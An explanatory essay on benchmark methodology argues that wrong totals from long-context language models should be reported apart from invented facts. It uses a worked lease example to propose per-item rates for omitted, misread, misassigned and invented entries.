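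A wrong total may even be the more dangerous error. The owner can check a rent for Okoye by opening one lease, but checking the total means finding every lease and adding up the rents, which is the work the model was supposed to save. An omitted lease is particularly hard to notice because the answer doesn't mention it.

Kalai and colleagues treat miscounting as hallucination. In 2025 they asked models, "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" and told them to answer only if they knew. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as seven. Kalai and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, which contains the word. A model that has all of Harlow's leases in its prompt and miscounts them makes the same kind of mistake.

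Liu and colleagues count any false claim about the reference world as a hallucination, and "$2,700" is false according to the leases. They distinguish hallucinations from planning errors, in which a model has a correct picture of the world but chooses a poor action. Stopping the search after two leases might be a planning error. But once the model states that Harlow's total is $2,700, it has made a false claim about the leases, which is a hallucination under the formal definition regardless of how the model reached it. If it had said, "Ruiz and Okoye together pay $2,700, and I haven't checked for other tenants", it would have made the same planning error without hallucinating.

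RIKER's description of hallucination also seems to cover wrong totals. Roig says the composite faithfulness score matches the everyday business meaning of "hallucination", which is "any confidently wrong answer when correct information was available". RIKER puts the whole collection in the prompt, so the correct information is available for every aggregation question. By that description, a confident wrong total should lower the score.

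Roig excludes aggregation errors because they combine several kinds of failure: missed documents, wrong computations and limits on working memory. But the composite score already combines misreadings, over-refusals and fabrications, so a mixture of causes isn't by itself a reason to exclude aggregation errors.

Buyers may also look only at the composite faithfulness score. At 200,000 tokens in January, Qwen3 Next had a composite faithfulness score of 88.1% but an aggregation accuracy of 59.6%. A company that bought it because of the first figure and then asked mostly for totals would get a usable answer only about six times in ten.

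### Why report them separately anyway

These arguments justify calling a wrong total a hallucination, but they don't justify counting wrong totals together with invented rents and publishing only the combined figure. An evaluator can call both hallucinations and still report two rates, as long as the aggregation score is as prominent as the fabrication rate.

We report the rates separately mainly because the errors need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain can reduce fabrication, but it's the wrong remedy for most wrong totals. The leases contain what the model needs to work out Harlow's rent, so a reply of "not stated" would be an over-refusal. A penalty for guessing might not help either, because a model that has overlooked Simms's lease may have no sign that anything is missing.

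For long collections, Roig suggests limiting the amount of text in the prompt or splitting an aggregation question into single-document lookups. In the lease example, software could prompt the model for the landlord and rent in each lease, then select Harlow's leases and add up the rents. The model would no longer have to keep track of the leases or do arithmetic. But it could still misread a lease, so a total over 20 leases would still be more likely to be wrong than a total over three.

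Other remedies address only tracking. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping a record outside the model and updating it as the model reads the text. The record uses HyperLogLog, a way to estimate how many different items have appeared without storing them all. This could keep a model from counting the same tenant twice, but it wouldn't stop the model from inventing a tenant. Developers who see only a pooled error rate can't tell whether such a tool is likely to help.

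Kalai and colleagues call both invented birthdays and miscounted letters hallucinations, but their explanations support separating the errors by cause. They attribute invented birthdays to the lack of any pattern from which a model could work out a birthday it hasn't learned. They attribute the miscounted Ds to a model that is poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling out the word and checking each letter, but the same remedy would not help it discover a stranger's birthday.

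Pooling aggregation errors with hallucinations would also make models difficult to compare across tests, because the combined rate would depend on each test's mix of questions even more than the composite score already does.

### Scoring the items in an answer

Reporting aggregation errors separately also leaves some inventions uncounted. Suppose a RIKER question asks for a list of Harlow's tenants and a model replies, "Ana Ruiz, Ben Okoye, Carla Simms and Orla Finch". Finch is invented, just as she would be in an answer to a probe question. RIKER's program compares the list with the correct one and lowers the aggregation accuracy, but the fabrication rate stays the same. Nobody has measured how often this happens in RIKER, although Roig suggests that future hallucination tests should ask for lists of specific items.

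Partial credit doesn't separate aggregation errors from hallucinations if it depends only on the final number. For numerical questions, Bertsch and colleagues multiply the score by 0.75 for each unit of error. If the right count is three, a model that answers two because it missed a lease and a model that answers four because it invented one both score 0.75.

A count can also be correct when the items counted are wrong. If a model counts Ruiz, Okoye and Patel as Harlow's three tenants, its count matches the key, but its evidence is incomplete because Simms is missing. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) addresses this by scoring the completeness of the evidence separately from the accuracy of the count.

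An evaluator can go further and classify every item. The question would have to ask for the working, for example: "List each of Harlow's tenants with their monthly rent, then give the total." Suppose the model replies with four tenants and a total of $5,500:

| Item | What the leases show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz, $1,200 | Harlow tenant, $1,200 | Correct |
| Ben Okoye, $1,200 | Harlow tenant, $1,500 | Misread |
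| Dev Patel, $2,000 | Meridian tenant, $2,000 | Misassigned |
| Orla Finch, $1,100 | No such tenant | Invented |
| Carla Simms, not listed | Harlow tenant, $900 | Omitted |

The evaluator can then calculate a rate for each kind of error:

- omission rate = omitted items ÷ items that belong in the answer = 1 ÷ 3, or 33%
- misreading rate = items with a wrong value ÷ listed items that belong = 1 ÷ 2, or 50%
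- misassignment rate = real items that don't belong ÷ all listed items = 1 ÷ 4, or 25%
- invention rate = items not in the documents ÷ all listed items = 1 ÷ 4, or 25%

The last check is whether the total matches the list. Here it does, since $1,200, $1,200, $2,000 and $1,100 add up to $5,500. The model added correctly, but its answer is $1,900 too high. Scoring only the total would record one wrong answer but none of the four errors that produced it. These checks would also distinguish the $4,700 that includes an invented lease from the $4,700 that swaps Patel for Simms.

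Evaluators should calculate the invention rate per item as well as per answer, because longer lists have more chances to include an invention. If 1% of the items a model lists are inventions, and they occur independently, about 3% of its three-item lists and 18% of its 20-item lists will contain at least one. The share of answers with an invention measures how often users will meet one, while the rate per item is better for comparing models on lists of different lengths.

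The method has weaknesses. Asking for a list changes the task, and writing down the rents may help a model add them correctly or make it more likely to run on without finishing. The list also may not reflect how the model reached its total. If the model writes "Carla Sims", a program that matches names strictly will record both an omission and an invention, when the only fault is a missing letter. With RAG, the evaluator also needs a record of which leases the search returned, because the search rather than the model may have caused an omission.

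### How many leases does Orla Finch have?

This question is both a count and a question about an absent entity, so it could belong with either the aggregation questions or the probes. Finch does not appear in the leases. A reply of "none" is supported if it means none of the leases is hers, and "She is not in the documents" is also correct. The second reply is more useful because the user learns from it that the name may be wrong.

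In RIKER, the expected answer to a question about an absent entity is "Unknown" or an equivalent. If the question asks for a count, a program that applied this rule strictly would mark "0" as a fabrication, even though the model had invented nothing. A program that treated it as an ordinary count question would accept "0" but might reject "Unknown". Evaluators who include count questions about absent entities should accept both answers.

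An answer of "two" is easier to classify. Finch has no leases, so the model can't have misread or miscounted them. It may have attributed another tenant's leases to her or made the number up, but either way the answer implies two leases that don't exist, so it should count as a fabrication. The same answer to "How many leases does Harlow have?" would be an aggregation error, since Harlow has three and the model has probably missed one.

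Zero is a worse answer when the question asks for a sum instead of a count. If a user asks how much rent Finch pays in total, "$0" is the correct sum of an empty list, but it suggests that she is a tenant who lives rent-free, which no lease supports. For sums, the evaluator should require the model to say that Finch is not in the documents.
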